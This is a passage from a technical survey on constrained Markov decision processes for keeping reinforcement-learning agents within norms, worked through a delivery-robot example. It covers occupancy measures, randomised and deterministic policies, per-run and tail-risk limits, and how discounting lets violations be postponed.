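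In Pacman, compliance lowered the agent's score by 369 points, or about 14%, at the largest setting. The agent ate 2.25 fewer ghosts, which would have been worth 450 points, so it made up part of the loss elsewhere.

The third experiment used a simulated network router that stores recently requested content, rather than a game. The router's existing policy was a standard rule, not a trained policy, and discarded whatever had gone unused for longest. Two new norms prohibited keeping news items longer than 10 time steps and discarding government content less than 20 steps old. Over five scenarios, planning three steps ahead reduced violations of the news norm from 5,290 to 370. Violations of the government-content norm fell to zero in four scenarios, but only from 95 to 88 in the other. In that scenario, requests for government content had filled the cache, so the router had to discard some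 of it too early.

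## Limiting expected violations: the constrained Markov decision process

In the blocked-road variant, no policy is certain to keep the robot out of the garden, so removing every action that risks entering it leaves the robot with no actions. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps every action and limits the expected violation cost instead. The designer looks for the policy with the highest return within that limit.

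Let $c_t$ be the violation cost at step $t$. The expected discounted violation cost from state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

$$V_c^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big].$$

If the agent starts in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s)$, its overall return is the average $V^\pi(\mu) = \sum_s \mu(s) V^\pi(s)$, and $V_c^\pi(\mu)$ is the same average of the costs. The CMDP is then the problem

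$$\text{maximise } V^\pi(\mu) \text{ over all policies } \pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi(\mu) \le d.$$

With several norms, each can have its own cost and limit. The maximum is over all policies, including those that randomise or depend on the whole history. Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the example of a government that must limit the spread of a virus while maintaining economic productivity. He writes the constraints as rewards that must stay above a threshold, which is the same problem with the signs reversed.

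### From policies to occupancy measures

Since a limit on the whole run rules out solving the problem state by state, the standard method is to search for the amount of time the agent should spend on each state-action pair, and not for a policy directly. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends on each pair:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

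The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1, provided the process never ends. We therefore assume that after the delivery the robot stays at the customer's door forever, with no reward and no cost. A robot that always takes the road then has shares of 0.1 for "road", 0.09 for "deliver" and 0.81 for staying at the door. If the interaction ended after each step with probability 0.1, each share would be the probability that the robot's last action was the corresponding one.

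Write $r(s,a)$ and $c(s,a)$ for the expected reward and violation cost of taking $a$ in $s$. Both totals are weighted sums of the shares:

$$V^\pi(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad V_c^\pi(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Not every table of shares is possible, because an agent can only spend time in a state that it starts in or moves to. To find the exact condition, take the total share of state $s$ and separate the first step from the rest. The first step contributes $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$. To be in $s$ at any later step, the agent must have been in some state $s'$ one step before, taken some action $a'$, and moved to $s$ with probability $P(s \mid s',a')$. Each of these visits comes one step later than the visit to $s'$, so it carries one more factor of $\gamma$. Adding everything up gives the flow equation

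$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} \rho(s',a')\,P(s \mid s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Conversely, any table of non-negative numbers that satisfies the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. To read the policy off the table, divide each share by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_b \rho(s,b)}.$$

If a state's total is zero, the agent never visits that state, and the policy can choose any action there. Under this policy, the flow equations become a system in the state totals alone, which has exactly one solution because of the discount factor $\gamma$. The state totals from the policy's own occupancy measure also solve this system, so they must equal the original totals.

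This argument also shows that stationary randomised policies are sufficient. The derivation of the flow equation assumed nothing about how the agent chooses its actions, so a policy that depends on the entire history also has an occupancy measure. The stationary policy computed from that measure has the same return and the same violation cost. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) matches policies in the same way for a much wider class of state spaces, which includes continuous quantities such as positions and speeds. The history-dependent policy and its stationary match agree only in their discounted averages. A robot that alternates between garden and road and a robot that tosses a suitably weighted coin each time can have the same occupancy measure but produce different sequences of violations.

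### The linear program

The whole problem is now linear in the unknown shares:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to} \quad & \text{the flow equation for every state},\\
& \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d,\\
& \rho(s,a) \ge 0 \text{ for every pair.}
\end{aligned}$$

A problem with a linear objective and linear constraints is a linear program, which general-purpose solvers can solve in polynomial time. With infinitely many states, the program has infinitely many unknowns. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* proves that, for countably many states, the optimal values of suitable finite versions converge to the optimal value of the infinite problem.

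The basic version of the robot example is small enough to solve by hand. Let $x$ be the share of "cut" and $y$ the share of "road". The robot always starts at the depot and never returns to it, so $x + y = 0.1$. The flow into state R gives "deliver" a share of $0.9y$. The return is therefore

$$10\,(10x + 10 \times 0.9y) = 100x + 90y = 9 + 10x,$$

and the violation cost is $10x$. With $d = 0.2$, the best choice is $x = 0.02$ and $y = 0.08$. Dividing by the total of 0.1 gives a policy that cuts through the garden with probability 0.2 and takes the road with probability 0.8. Its value is 9.2. Each extra unit of permitted violation cost is worth one unit of return here. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, and "Learning a policy under a violation limit" describes methods that search for it.

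In the blocked-road variant, a robot that takes the road also enters the garden one step later with probability 0.1. The total cost of cutting with probability $p$ is

$$p + (1-p) \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09 + 0.91p.$$

Even a robot that never cuts at the depot has a cost of 0.09, so any limit below 0.09, including 0, is infeasible. With $d = 0.2$ the robot may cut with probability $0.11/0.91$, or about 0.121, for a value of about 9.12. The budget-keeping shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allowed it to cut with probability only 1/9, or about 0.111, under a limit of 0.2 on the probability of a violation. The CMDP allows slightly more because it counts the later violation at 0.9 of its cost. As a result, the robot enters the garden on 20.9% of trips (see "What discounting does to a limit on violations").

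With a limit of exactly 0, this approach reduces to the methods of the previous section. Violation costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the probability of any violation is zero.

### How much randomisation an optimal policy needs

The robot's optimal policy randomises in one state, between two actions. More generally, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) prove in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that if a problem with $M$ constraints has a feasible policy, it has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. An agent with a thousand states and three norms therefore needs to randomise in at most three states.

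For finite problems, this follows from the geometry of linear programs. If a linear program of this kind has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of flow equations plus the number of limits. There are $M$ limits and one flow equation per state. Every state that the agent visits has at least one non-zero share, so at most $M$ non-zero shares are left for additional actions. States that the agent never visits drop out of the count along with their equations.

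A stationary policy that randomises in only a few states can still require many random choices, because a run may visit those states repeatedly. If the robot returned to the depot every morning, it would have to choose at random every morning. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore construct another optimal policy, which becomes deterministic and stationary from some step onwards. Before that step, randomisation and changes over time may each add at most $M$ actions in total. The number of constraints therefore limits the number of random choices along any run.

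One can also draw lots only once, to choose a deterministic policy that is then always followed. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, prove under mild conditions that a problem with $J$ constraints has an optimal solution that mixes at most $J+1$ deterministic stationary policies. Their theorem concerns undiscounted totals in problems that can end, as the delivery does, and they credit earlier work with the discounted case. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, call the operation splitting, because it divides the occupancy measure of a randomised policy into those of simpler policies. The company could draw lots in the factory, so that one delivery robot in five always cuts through the garden and the other four always take the road.

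### Deterministic policies

A designer who rules out randomisation has to accept a lower return. At $d = 0.2$, the robot's only feasible deterministic policy is "road", with a value of 9 instead of the 9.2 possible with randomisation. Feinberg (2000) also proved, in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

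With two limits, it is already NP-hard to find out whether any deterministic policy is feasible. Szepesvári's proof starts from a directed graph with $N$ vertices. Each vertex becomes a state, each outgoing edge becomes an action, and the agent earns 1 whenever it leaves a chosen vertex $s_0$, where it also starts. A deterministic stationary policy selects one edge per vertex, so the agent follows a fixed path. If the path first returns to $s_0$ after $m$ steps, the agent's total is

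$$1 + \gamma^m + \gamma^{2m} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^m}.$$

If the path never returns, the total is 1. We then impose an upper and a lower limit that together force the total to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. With three vertices and $\gamma = 1/2$, the required total is 8/7, whereas a loop through only two vertices would give 4/3. The agent can meet both limits only by visiting every vertex once before returning. Such a tour is called a Hamiltonian cycle, and deciding whether a graph contains one is NP-complete.

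This difficulty doesn't arise with a single limit on violations. The designer can check whether any policy meets the limit by solving an ordinary MDP that minimises the violation cost. Some deterministic policy achieves the minimum, and if that policy exceeds the limit, so does every other policy. Finding the best feasible deterministic policy is still hard, but *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) shows that it can be approximated as closely as desired in polynomial time.

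For each possible return, McMahan's method finds the lowest violation cost at which a deterministic policy can earn at least that much, and then picks the highest return whose violation cost is within the limit. For the robot, a return of 9 has a violation cost of 0 and a return of 10 has a violation cost of 1, so with $d = 0.2$ the method picks 9. In larger problems, the method extends each state with a demand, which is the return the agent still has to earn from there. The agent then chooses both an action and how to divide the demand among the possible next states. The method rounds the demands to keep their number manageable, which can lower the return slightly but cannot make the policy exceed the limit. The resulting policy is deterministic but has to keep track of its current demand.

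Constraints do not always make randomisation worthwhile. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) constrains an agent's resources instead of its expected costs, and in that setting some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, although finding one is NP-hard. Randomisation helps in a CMDP because the limit applies to an average, which the agent can adjust by changing the probabilities of its actions.

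### The best policy depends on where the agent starts

In an MDP without constraints, one policy is optimal for every starting state. Szepesvári shows that this fails in a CMDP, using an example with two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 on a second scale. In the right state, the agent can only stay, which scores 1 on both. The expected total on the second scale must be at least 0. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0, so only the first step counts.

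Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75, and stays there with probability $p$. Its score on the second scale is

$$0.25 - 0.75(1-p),$$

which is at least 0 if $p \ge 2/3$. Its reward is $0.25 + 0.75(1-p)$, which falls as $p$ rises. The best policy therefore stays with probability 2/3 and has a value of 0.5. The only feasible deterministic policy always stays, and has a value of 0.25. If the agent started on the left half the time, it could always move right, for a value of 1. If it always started on the left, it would always have to stay.

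The two states are linked because runs that start on the right do better on the second scale than the constraint requires, and this surplus offsets the shortfall of runs that start on the left. The fewer runs start on the right, the less shortfall they can offset.

A policy computed for one starting distribution can therefore break the limit under another. If the share of runs starting on the left rises from 75% to 90% and the agent keeps staying with probability 2/3, its score on the second scale falls to $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$. This is worrying for norms because a designer may test a robot in one district and then sell it in another. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that a policy can adapt to its starting state, but this requires solving a separate problem for each starting state, which is impractical when there are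 many.

Tercan and Ozay also offer a way to check whether an old policy is still good enough when the starting distribution changes. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the first. In Szepesvári's example, the dual solution for a 75% chance of starting on the left has a value of 0 for a start on the left and 2 for a start on the right. These values satisfy the dual's constraints for any other starting distribution, so they always give an upper bound on the best achievable return. If the chance of starting on the left drops to 60%, the bound is $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. The old policy still meets the limit and has a return of 0.6, so solving the problem again could add at most 0.2. In Tercan and Ozay's numerical comparison of three such bounds, this one was the tightest.

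### What a limit on the average permits

A CMDP with $d = 0.2$ permits deliberate violations as well as accidental ones, provided their expected total stays within the limit. The optimal policy uses the whole limit, so on one trip in five the robot drives through the garden even though the road is available. The formalism does not distinguish these violations from the unavoidable ones at state B.

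The average also gives little information about how violations are distributed across runs. Leaving discounting aside, an expected cost of 0.2 could mean one violation in each of a fifth of all runs, or twenty violations in one run out of a hundred and none in the others, which the neighbours in that one run would find hard to accept.

Another problem is that the limit applies only to the expected cost calculated at the start. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that has to drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but may have rocks, which cause wheel damage with a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected cost must not exceed 5. The rover cannot see the terrain directly and relies on a sensor that is right 80% of the time. Before the reading, the probability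 of rocks in tunnel A is 0.5, so its expected cost is 5, which is within the limit. The expected cost rises to 8 after a reading of "rocky" and falls to 2 after a reading of "clear".

The two sensor readings are equally likely, so a rover that enters tunnel A regardless of the reading has an expected cost of exactly 5. In a simplified version of the problem, this policy is optimal, with a return of 12 against 10 for a rover that commits to tunnel B. In half of all runs, the rover drives into a tunnel that is probably rocky, at an expected cost of 8, when a safe tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and point out that it comes from the formulation of the problem, not from any particular algorithm.

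It also makes replanning inconsistent. If the rover solves the problem again after a reading of "rocky", with the limit still at 5, it chooses tunnel B. The new plan differs from the original even though nothing unforeseen has happened. A rover that sets out for tunnel A and replans on the way does worse than one that chose tunnel B from the beginning.

Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on the norm. If a town allows a delivery company a certain total of noise per month, the company can sensibly use the allowance where it gains most, and the town cares about the average over runs. But the garden's owner has a claim against each robot that drives over her flowers, and it doesn't help her that other robots took the road.

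### The objection to randomised compliance

Many people object more to randomised policies than to allowing some violations. Szepesvári writes that in many applications randomisation is "just too hard to sell". A website that randomly chooses what each customer sees will face questions about accountability, reproducibility and explainability, and he expects the same in engineering applications such as autonomous driving. McMahan asks the reader to imagine a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

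Szepesvári considers the reply that carefully controlled pseudo-random numbers would make the robot's choices reproducible, so that an investigator could reconstruct why it cut through the garden on a certain day. He concedes that this leaves accountability and explainability unsolved. The results of Feinberg and Shwartz and of Piunovskiy and Zhang support a stronger reply, since an optimal policy needs only a few random choices, or a single one before the robot leaves the factory, after which the robot is as predictable as any other machine. If even one random choice is unacceptable, McMahan's algorithm finds a nearly optimal deterministic policy, though with a lower return.

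These replies address the complaint about unpredictability but don't help the garden's owner, because a robot that the factory has assigned to the garden is perfectly predictable and violates the norm on every trip. Requiring deterministic policies doesn't solve the problem in general. As Ho and colleagues stress, the rover that enters tunnel A after every reading follows a deterministic policy. The deeper objection is to offsetting violations in one run with compliance in another, which remains possible when the policy is deterministic.

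### Limits on every run, every state and the worst runs

Several stricter limits restrict this trade. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require every run to stay within a budget $B$ at every moment:

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k} c_t \le B \text{ for every } k\Big] = 1.$$

Their motivating example is a car, which stops when it runs out of fuel even if its expected consumption is within the limit. They show that policies optimal under a limit on the average can violate this condition by an arbitrarily large amount. Checking at every moment matters when costs can be negative, as when the car refuels. Violation costs are never negative, so for norms it is enough to check the total at the end.

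The agent must now track how much of the budget it has used. A robot that makes ten trips a day and may enter the garden once must record whether it has already done so. Without that record, it must either always stay out or risk a second violation. But the agent no longer gains anything by randomising. Every action that a feasible randomised policy might take in a given situation must keep the agent within budget, so the agent can take the best of those actions.

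Finding the optimal policy is NP-hard because the knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit, is a special case. The difficulty comes from costs with many digits, which can add up to a huge number of different totals. If every violation costs 1, the running total is a whole number between 0 and $B$, and including it in the state makes the state space at most $B+1$ times larger. A designer can then apply the deletion procedure from the previous section to the extended states.

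A second kind of limit applies the average in every state that the agent can reach:

$$V_c^\pi(s) \le d \quad \text{for every reachable state } s.$$

This stops the agent from committing extra violations in runs from one state because it commits few in runs from another. In Szepesvári's example, the agent would always have to stay on the left. He describes work at DeepMind that imposes constraints for many starting states at once, with a neural network predicting a separate multiplier for each state. But a limit of this kind doesn't take past violations into account, so a robot that has crossed nine gardens today has the same allowance for the rest of the day as one that has crossed none.

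Ho and colleagues count the past as well. Let $W(h_t)$ be the discounted expected cost of the actions that the agent has already taken in history $h_t$. They require

$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t\, V_c^\pi(h_t) \le d \quad \text{for every history } h_t \text{ that the policy can produce,}$$

where $V_c^\pi(h_t)$ is the expected cost from then on. After a reading of "rocky", the rover has to take tunnel B. Ho and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is optimal under this limit if any policy satisfies it, and that the principle of optimality holds again. They describe the limit as a compromise between the average and the worst case. It is a compromise for the rover, which never learns for certain whether there are rocks ahead. For an agent that observes its state and its violations, $W(h_t)$ is the cost it has actually incurred, so the condition puts the same limit on the discounted cost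 of every run.

Limits on tail risk allow violations in some runs but restrict how bad the worst runs can be. Let $Z = \sum_t \gamma^t c_t$ be the discounted violation cost of a single run, and write $(x)_+$ for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One option is to limit the expected excess over a level $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z - \eta)_+\big] \le \kappa.$$

This separates the two distributions above that had the same average. Without discounting and with $\eta = 1$, the excess is 0 if a fifth of all runs contain one violation, and 0.19 if one run in a hundred contains twenty. Another option is to limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs:

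$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_\eta \Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\eta)_+\big]\Big\} \le d.$$

*Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) works with a similar quantity, the expected shortfall below a given level, for long-run averages. This shortfall refers to the amount received at each step, so it is a linear function of the occupancy measure, and the problem is still a linear program. But an occupancy measure doesn't record which violations happened in the same run, so to limit the excess of a whole run, the designer again has to add the running total to the state.

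The table applies a limit of 0.2 to the delivery robot in four ways.

| Limit of 0.2 on | Condition | Basic version: highest probability of cutting, and value | Blocked-road variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost from the start | $V_c^\pi(s_0) \le 0.2$ | 0.2, value 9.2 | 0.121, value 9.12 |
| Expected cost from every reachable state | $V_c^\pi(s) \le 0.2$ | 0.2, value 9.2 | no feasible policy |
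| Cost of every run | $\Pr[Z \le 0.2] = 1$ | 0, value 9 | no feasible policy |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of runs | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(Z) \le 0.2$ | 0.02, value 9.02 | no feasible policy |

In the blocked-road variant, the robot can satisfy only the limit on the average from the start. It cannot satisfy the others because a violation is certain once it has reached B, and it reaches B on at least one trip in ten unless it cuts through the garden more often. Raising the limit on every run to 1 would make the problem feasible, but the robot could then cut through the garden on every trip, since each trip contains at most one violation. A limit on every run ignores how likely a violation is, whereas the average assigns "road" a cost of 0.09 and "cut" a cost of 1.

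## What discounting does to a limit on violations

In the blocked-road variant, discounting lets the robot enter the garden on 20.9% of trips under a limit of 0.2. To hold it to 20%, the designer would have to lower the limit to about 0.191. The correction is small because the trip has only two steps. Over hundreds of steps, discounting can make a limit on violations almost ineffective.

### Two readings of the discount factor

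One reading of $\gamma$ is a preference for having things sooner. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, trace this preference in economics to the return on investment, because a dollar received now can earn interest and so is worth more than a dollar received next year. The other reading is the chance of survival that Murphy describes, which suits reliability engineering, where a system can fail at any step.

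The average lifetime, $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, is called the horizon. For $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 steps, but later steps still carry 37% of the total weight.

The meaning of a discounted total of violations depends on what $\gamma$ represents. If $\gamma$ is the probability that the process continues after each step, the process reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, and the discounted total is the expected number of violations before it ends. If $\gamma$ expresses a preference, the violation at step $t$ still happens but counts for less. The investment argument doesn't justify this, because the garden's owner earns no interest if her flowers are crushed next year instead of this year. Often neither reading applies, and the designer chose $\gamma$ to keep returns finite or to make learning more stable.

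### A limit of one violation

Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of $d = 1$, and number the steps from 0. A robot that violates a norm with probability 0.01 at every step has an expected discounted violation cost of

$$\frac{0.01}{1-0.99} = 1,$$

so it just meets the limit. This is probably what the designer had in mind. But a robot that complies up to and including step 458, and violates the norm at every later step, has a cost of

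$$\sum_{t=459}^{\infty} 0.99^t = \frac{0.99^{459}}{1-0.99} \approx 0.992,$$

and it meets the limit too. A violation at step 500 counts as only about 0.0066, so it takes some 150 of them to weigh as much as one violation at the start.

If robots broke down with probability 0.01 after each step, fewer than one in a hundred would reach step 459, and the robots would average fewer than one violation each. But if every robot runs for 1,000 steps, each commits 541 violations.

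Discounting the reward at the same rate doesn't prevent this. Suppose each violation earns a reward of 1 and compliance earns nothing. Any policy that reaches the limit then has a return of exactly 1, whether it violates the norm once at the first step, 1% of the time forever, or almost continuously from step 458 onwards. The CMDP ranks these policies equally, so which one the agent learns may depend on details of the algorithm.

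Only some of the stricter limits from the previous section rule out the late violator. It fails a limit of 1 on the expected cost from every reachable state, because at step 459 its expected cost from then on is 100. It passes the limit that Ho and colleagues propose for every history, because that limit discounts the remaining cost back to the start.

The problem can be worse if the cost measures harm instead of counting violations. *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC* (2021) points out that a discounted total can be finite even if the cost per step grows without bound, provided the cost grows more slowly than the discount shrinks it. For example, a harm that starts at 0.005 and grows by 0.5% per step has a discounted total of 0.99, which is within the limit of 1, even though the harm per step exceeds 100 by step 2,000.

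### Converting to a limit per episode

People usually think about violations per trip, per day or per episode. If violations occur at a steady rate over an episode of $T$ steps, a discounted limit $d$ corresponds to an undiscounted limit of

$$d_{\text{episode}} = d \cdot \frac{T(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the factor is almost exactly 10, so a discounted limit of 1 corresponds to about ten violations per episode.

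The formula fails when the rate isn't steady. The late violator commits 541 violations in such an episode and still meets the discounted limit. A robot that violates the norm only at the first two steps has a discounted cost of 1.99, which exceeds the limit.

Without assuming a steady rate, the designer knows only that each violation counts as at least $\gamma^{T-1}$, so the expected number per episode is at most $d/\gamma^{T-1}$. For an episode of 10 steps and a limit of 1, this bound is 1.09, so the discounted and undiscounted limits nearly agree. For 1,000 steps, it is about 23,000, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the number of steps. The conversion is safe when the episode is much shorter than the horizon.

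### Postponing a violation instead of avoiding it

Return to the robot at B, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose that it can also wait there for no reward and no violation cost. The limit, counted from B, is 0.05. The robot could draw lots once, cross the garden immediately with probability 0.05, and otherwise wait forever. It would then violate the norm in 5% of runs. Alternatively, it could cross with probability $q \approx 0.0052$ at every step. Its expected discounted violation cost would be

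$$\frac{q}{1-0.9(1-q)} = 0.05,$$

the same as before, and so would its return of 0.5. But this robot is certain to cross eventually, after about 190 steps on average. The two policies have the same occupancy measure, and the second is the stationary policy that the linear program yields. A limit of 0.05 thus allows a violation in every run, provided the violations come late enough.

An agent that minimises discounted violations can prefer to postpone them. Let $\gamma$ be 0.99 again, and suppose that driving through the garden once, now, would let the robot fetch the key to a lawful route. Without the key, it will have to drive through the garden ten times in a row, starting at step 300. Those ten violations have a discounted count of about 0.47, while a single violation now counts as 1, so the robot chooses the ten later violations. The agent would choose full compliance if it were possible,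 because the discounted count would then be zero, so it prefers postponement only when avoiding later violations requires an earlier violation or the risk of one. Under a limit, an agent may also postpone a violation because avoiding it would reduce its reward. The same caution applies to a theorem about normative restraining bolts, a method based on penalties, because the theorem also concerns a discounted count (see "Penalties for violations and priorities among norms").

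Sometimes the norm-giver wants a violation postponed. If a utility has to interrupt a hospital's power supply, the hospital would much rather have the interruption next month, when it can have a generator ready. Delay also has value if the violation may become unnecessary, for example because the roadworks could finish while the robot waits at B. The designer can model that chance in the transition probabilities. An undiscounted count then already favours waiting, so discounting as well would count the same benefit twice. The garden's owner gains nothing from a delay unless it gives her time to move her flowers.

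### Undiscounted totals and long-run averages

If every run ends after $T$ steps, the designer can limit the plain count:

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\Big] \le d.$$

*FISAR* (2020), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that such a sum can also express a rule for each individual step, by counting each violation as 1. A limit of 0 then forbids all violations. When some violations are tolerable, a limit on the whole episode lets the agent decide at which steps to use its allowance, which the designer could hardly work out in advance.

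Counting violations without discounting also causes problems. Over a fixed number of steps, the best policy may depend on how many steps are left, so the state has to include a clock. Nothing that happens after the last step is counted, so a robot may leave a garden gate open at the end of its shift. If the process never ends, even a steady violation rate of one in a million gives an infinite total. *Constrained total undiscounted continuous-time Markov decision processes* (2013) describes the undiscounted continuous-time problem as "more delicate" than the discounted one.

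For a process without an end, one alternative is to limit the long-run average cost per step:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\Big] \le d.$$

The late violator has an average of 1, the worst possible, so this limit rules it out. But the average is usually insensitive to present and short-term conditions, as Feinberg and Shwartz observe. A robot that violates a norm for its first million steps and complies afterwards has an average of 0. The delivery robot also has an average of 0, whatever it does, because it makes one delivery and then stands at the customer's door forever. The average becomes informative only if the robot goes back to the depot for more parcels.

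Combining an average limit on violations with a discounted reward can also leave no optimal policy. Suppose again that each violation earns a reward of 1, and that the average violation cost must be 0. The robot can violate the norm for 1,000 steps and then comply, for a return of 99.996 out of a possible 100. One more step of violation would always be slightly better, so no policy is optimal. Feinberg and Shwartz report the same difficulty for weighted sums of a discounted and an average reward, although some policies come as close as desired to the best value. They also mention a practical use of such sums in a system for managing a state's road surfaces.

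The table compares three policies under these measures, with a second discount factor of 0.999 added.

| Policy | Discounted cost, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Discounted cost, $\gamma = 0.999$ | Expected violations in 1,000 steps | Long-run average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violate at the first step only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Violate with probability 0.01 at every step | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Comply through step 458, then always violate | 0.99 | 632 | 541 | 1 |

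### A separate discount factor for violations

The designer can discount violations at a different rate from rewards. *FISAR* uses the same factor for both only to keep the notation simple. Raising the factor for violations to 0.999 puts the late violator over the limit, as the table shows, but a robot that starts violating the norm at step 6,905 would still meet a limit of 1.

Whether rewards or violations have the higher discount factor matters more than the size of the gap. Suppose the factor is 0.99 for rewards and 0.9 for violations, and each violation still earns a reward of 1. The later a violation occurs, the less it counts toward the limit, and this weight shrinks much faster than the violation's discounted reward. Under a limit of 1, the best policy complies for 21 steps, violates the norm at the next step with probability 0.14, and then violates it at every step forever, for a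 return of about 80. If violations instead have the higher factor, say 0.999, the best policy violates the norm once, at the first step, for a return of 1. A designer who wants to discourage postponing violations should therefore not discount them more steeply than rewards.

This example also shows that stationary policies are no longer sufficient. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the best stationary policy violates the norm 10% of the time and has a return of only 10. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that stationary policies can also fail when the objective adds up rewards with different discount factors. Even a finite model may have no stationary policy that comes close to the best value.

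Feinberg and Shwartz (1995) prove in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* that if a feasible policy exists, then, as with a single discount factor, some optimal policy is deterministic and stationary from a certain step onwards, and the number of constraints limits how much it randomises before then. The policy above has this form, with one constraint and one random choice. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm that computes an optimal policy for one discounted objective and one limit with a different discount factor.

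Using many different discount factors makes the problem much harder if the designer insists on a stationary policy. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites Feinberg's *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* for the theorem that checking feasibility among stationary policies is NP-hard with $m$ states and $2m-1$ constraints, each with its own discount factor. The proof again uses tours of a graph. With one discount factor, a randomised policy can mix short and long tours to get the required total. Enough totals with different factors determine the whole distribution of return times, so even a randomised stationary policy has to visit every state before it returns. A designer with three norms and a thousand states has far fewer constraints than the 1,999 in the theorem.

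A second discount factor is also harder to interpret. Feinberg and Shwartz warn in *Mixed Criteria* that problems with several discount factors cannot, in general, be read as problems with several time scales. If a robot's reward is discounted by 0.99 because that is its chance of surviving each step, a factor of 0.999 for violations needs some other justification, since the robot has only one lifetime.

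### What benchmarks and libraries measure

Published experiments often define the limit on one quantity and report another. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, defines the constraint as a limit on the discounted cost over an infinite horizon, but its results give the cost per episode relative to a limit of 25. Its predecessor, OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, also reports the average total cost per episode, along with the average cost over the whole of training.

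A limit of 25 violations in an episode of 1,000 steps allows one violation in every 40 steps. If the same limit applied to the discounted sum of violations with $\gamma = 0.99$, it would allow one in every four steps.

*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a library of algorithms for such problems. The documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* lists a separate discount factor for costs, but the source code adjusts the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on each unit of violation cost, by comparing the mean cost per episode with the limit. The multiplier therefore responds to the undiscounted episode total, while the estimates that guide changes to the policy use discounted costs.

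This combination closes part of the loophole, because implementations of policy-gradient methods usually discount from the step at which the agent acts, not from the start of the episode. A violation at step 500 therefore counts in full against the action taken at that step. But if an action at step 0 makes that violation unavoidable, it counts as only 0.0066 of a violation against the earlier action, and the penalty would have to be about 150 times higher to deter that action as strongly as an immediate violation. *Saute RL* (2022), which presents a method designed to keep almost every run safe, also lists a "safety discount factor" of 0.99 among its training settings.

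*SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to 0 for every baseline and reports a safety probability for each. In theory, the discount factor makes no difference at a limit of 0, because that limit rules out any chance of a violation. But during training the agent has only estimates of the cost, and noise in those estimates can easily hide a cost of 0.0066.

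## Learning a policy under a violation limit

The linear program for a CMDP requires the transition probabilities and has one unknown for every state-action pair, so it is impractical for most real robots. Most learning algorithms instead penalize the agent for each violation and adjust the penalty until violations stay within the limit.

### Replacing the limit with a price

The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which is never negative. It appears in the Lagrangian, the expected return minus $\lambda$ times the amount by which the expected violation cost exceeds the limit:

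$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V^\pi(\mu) - \lambda\,\big(V_c^\pi(\mu) - d\big).$$

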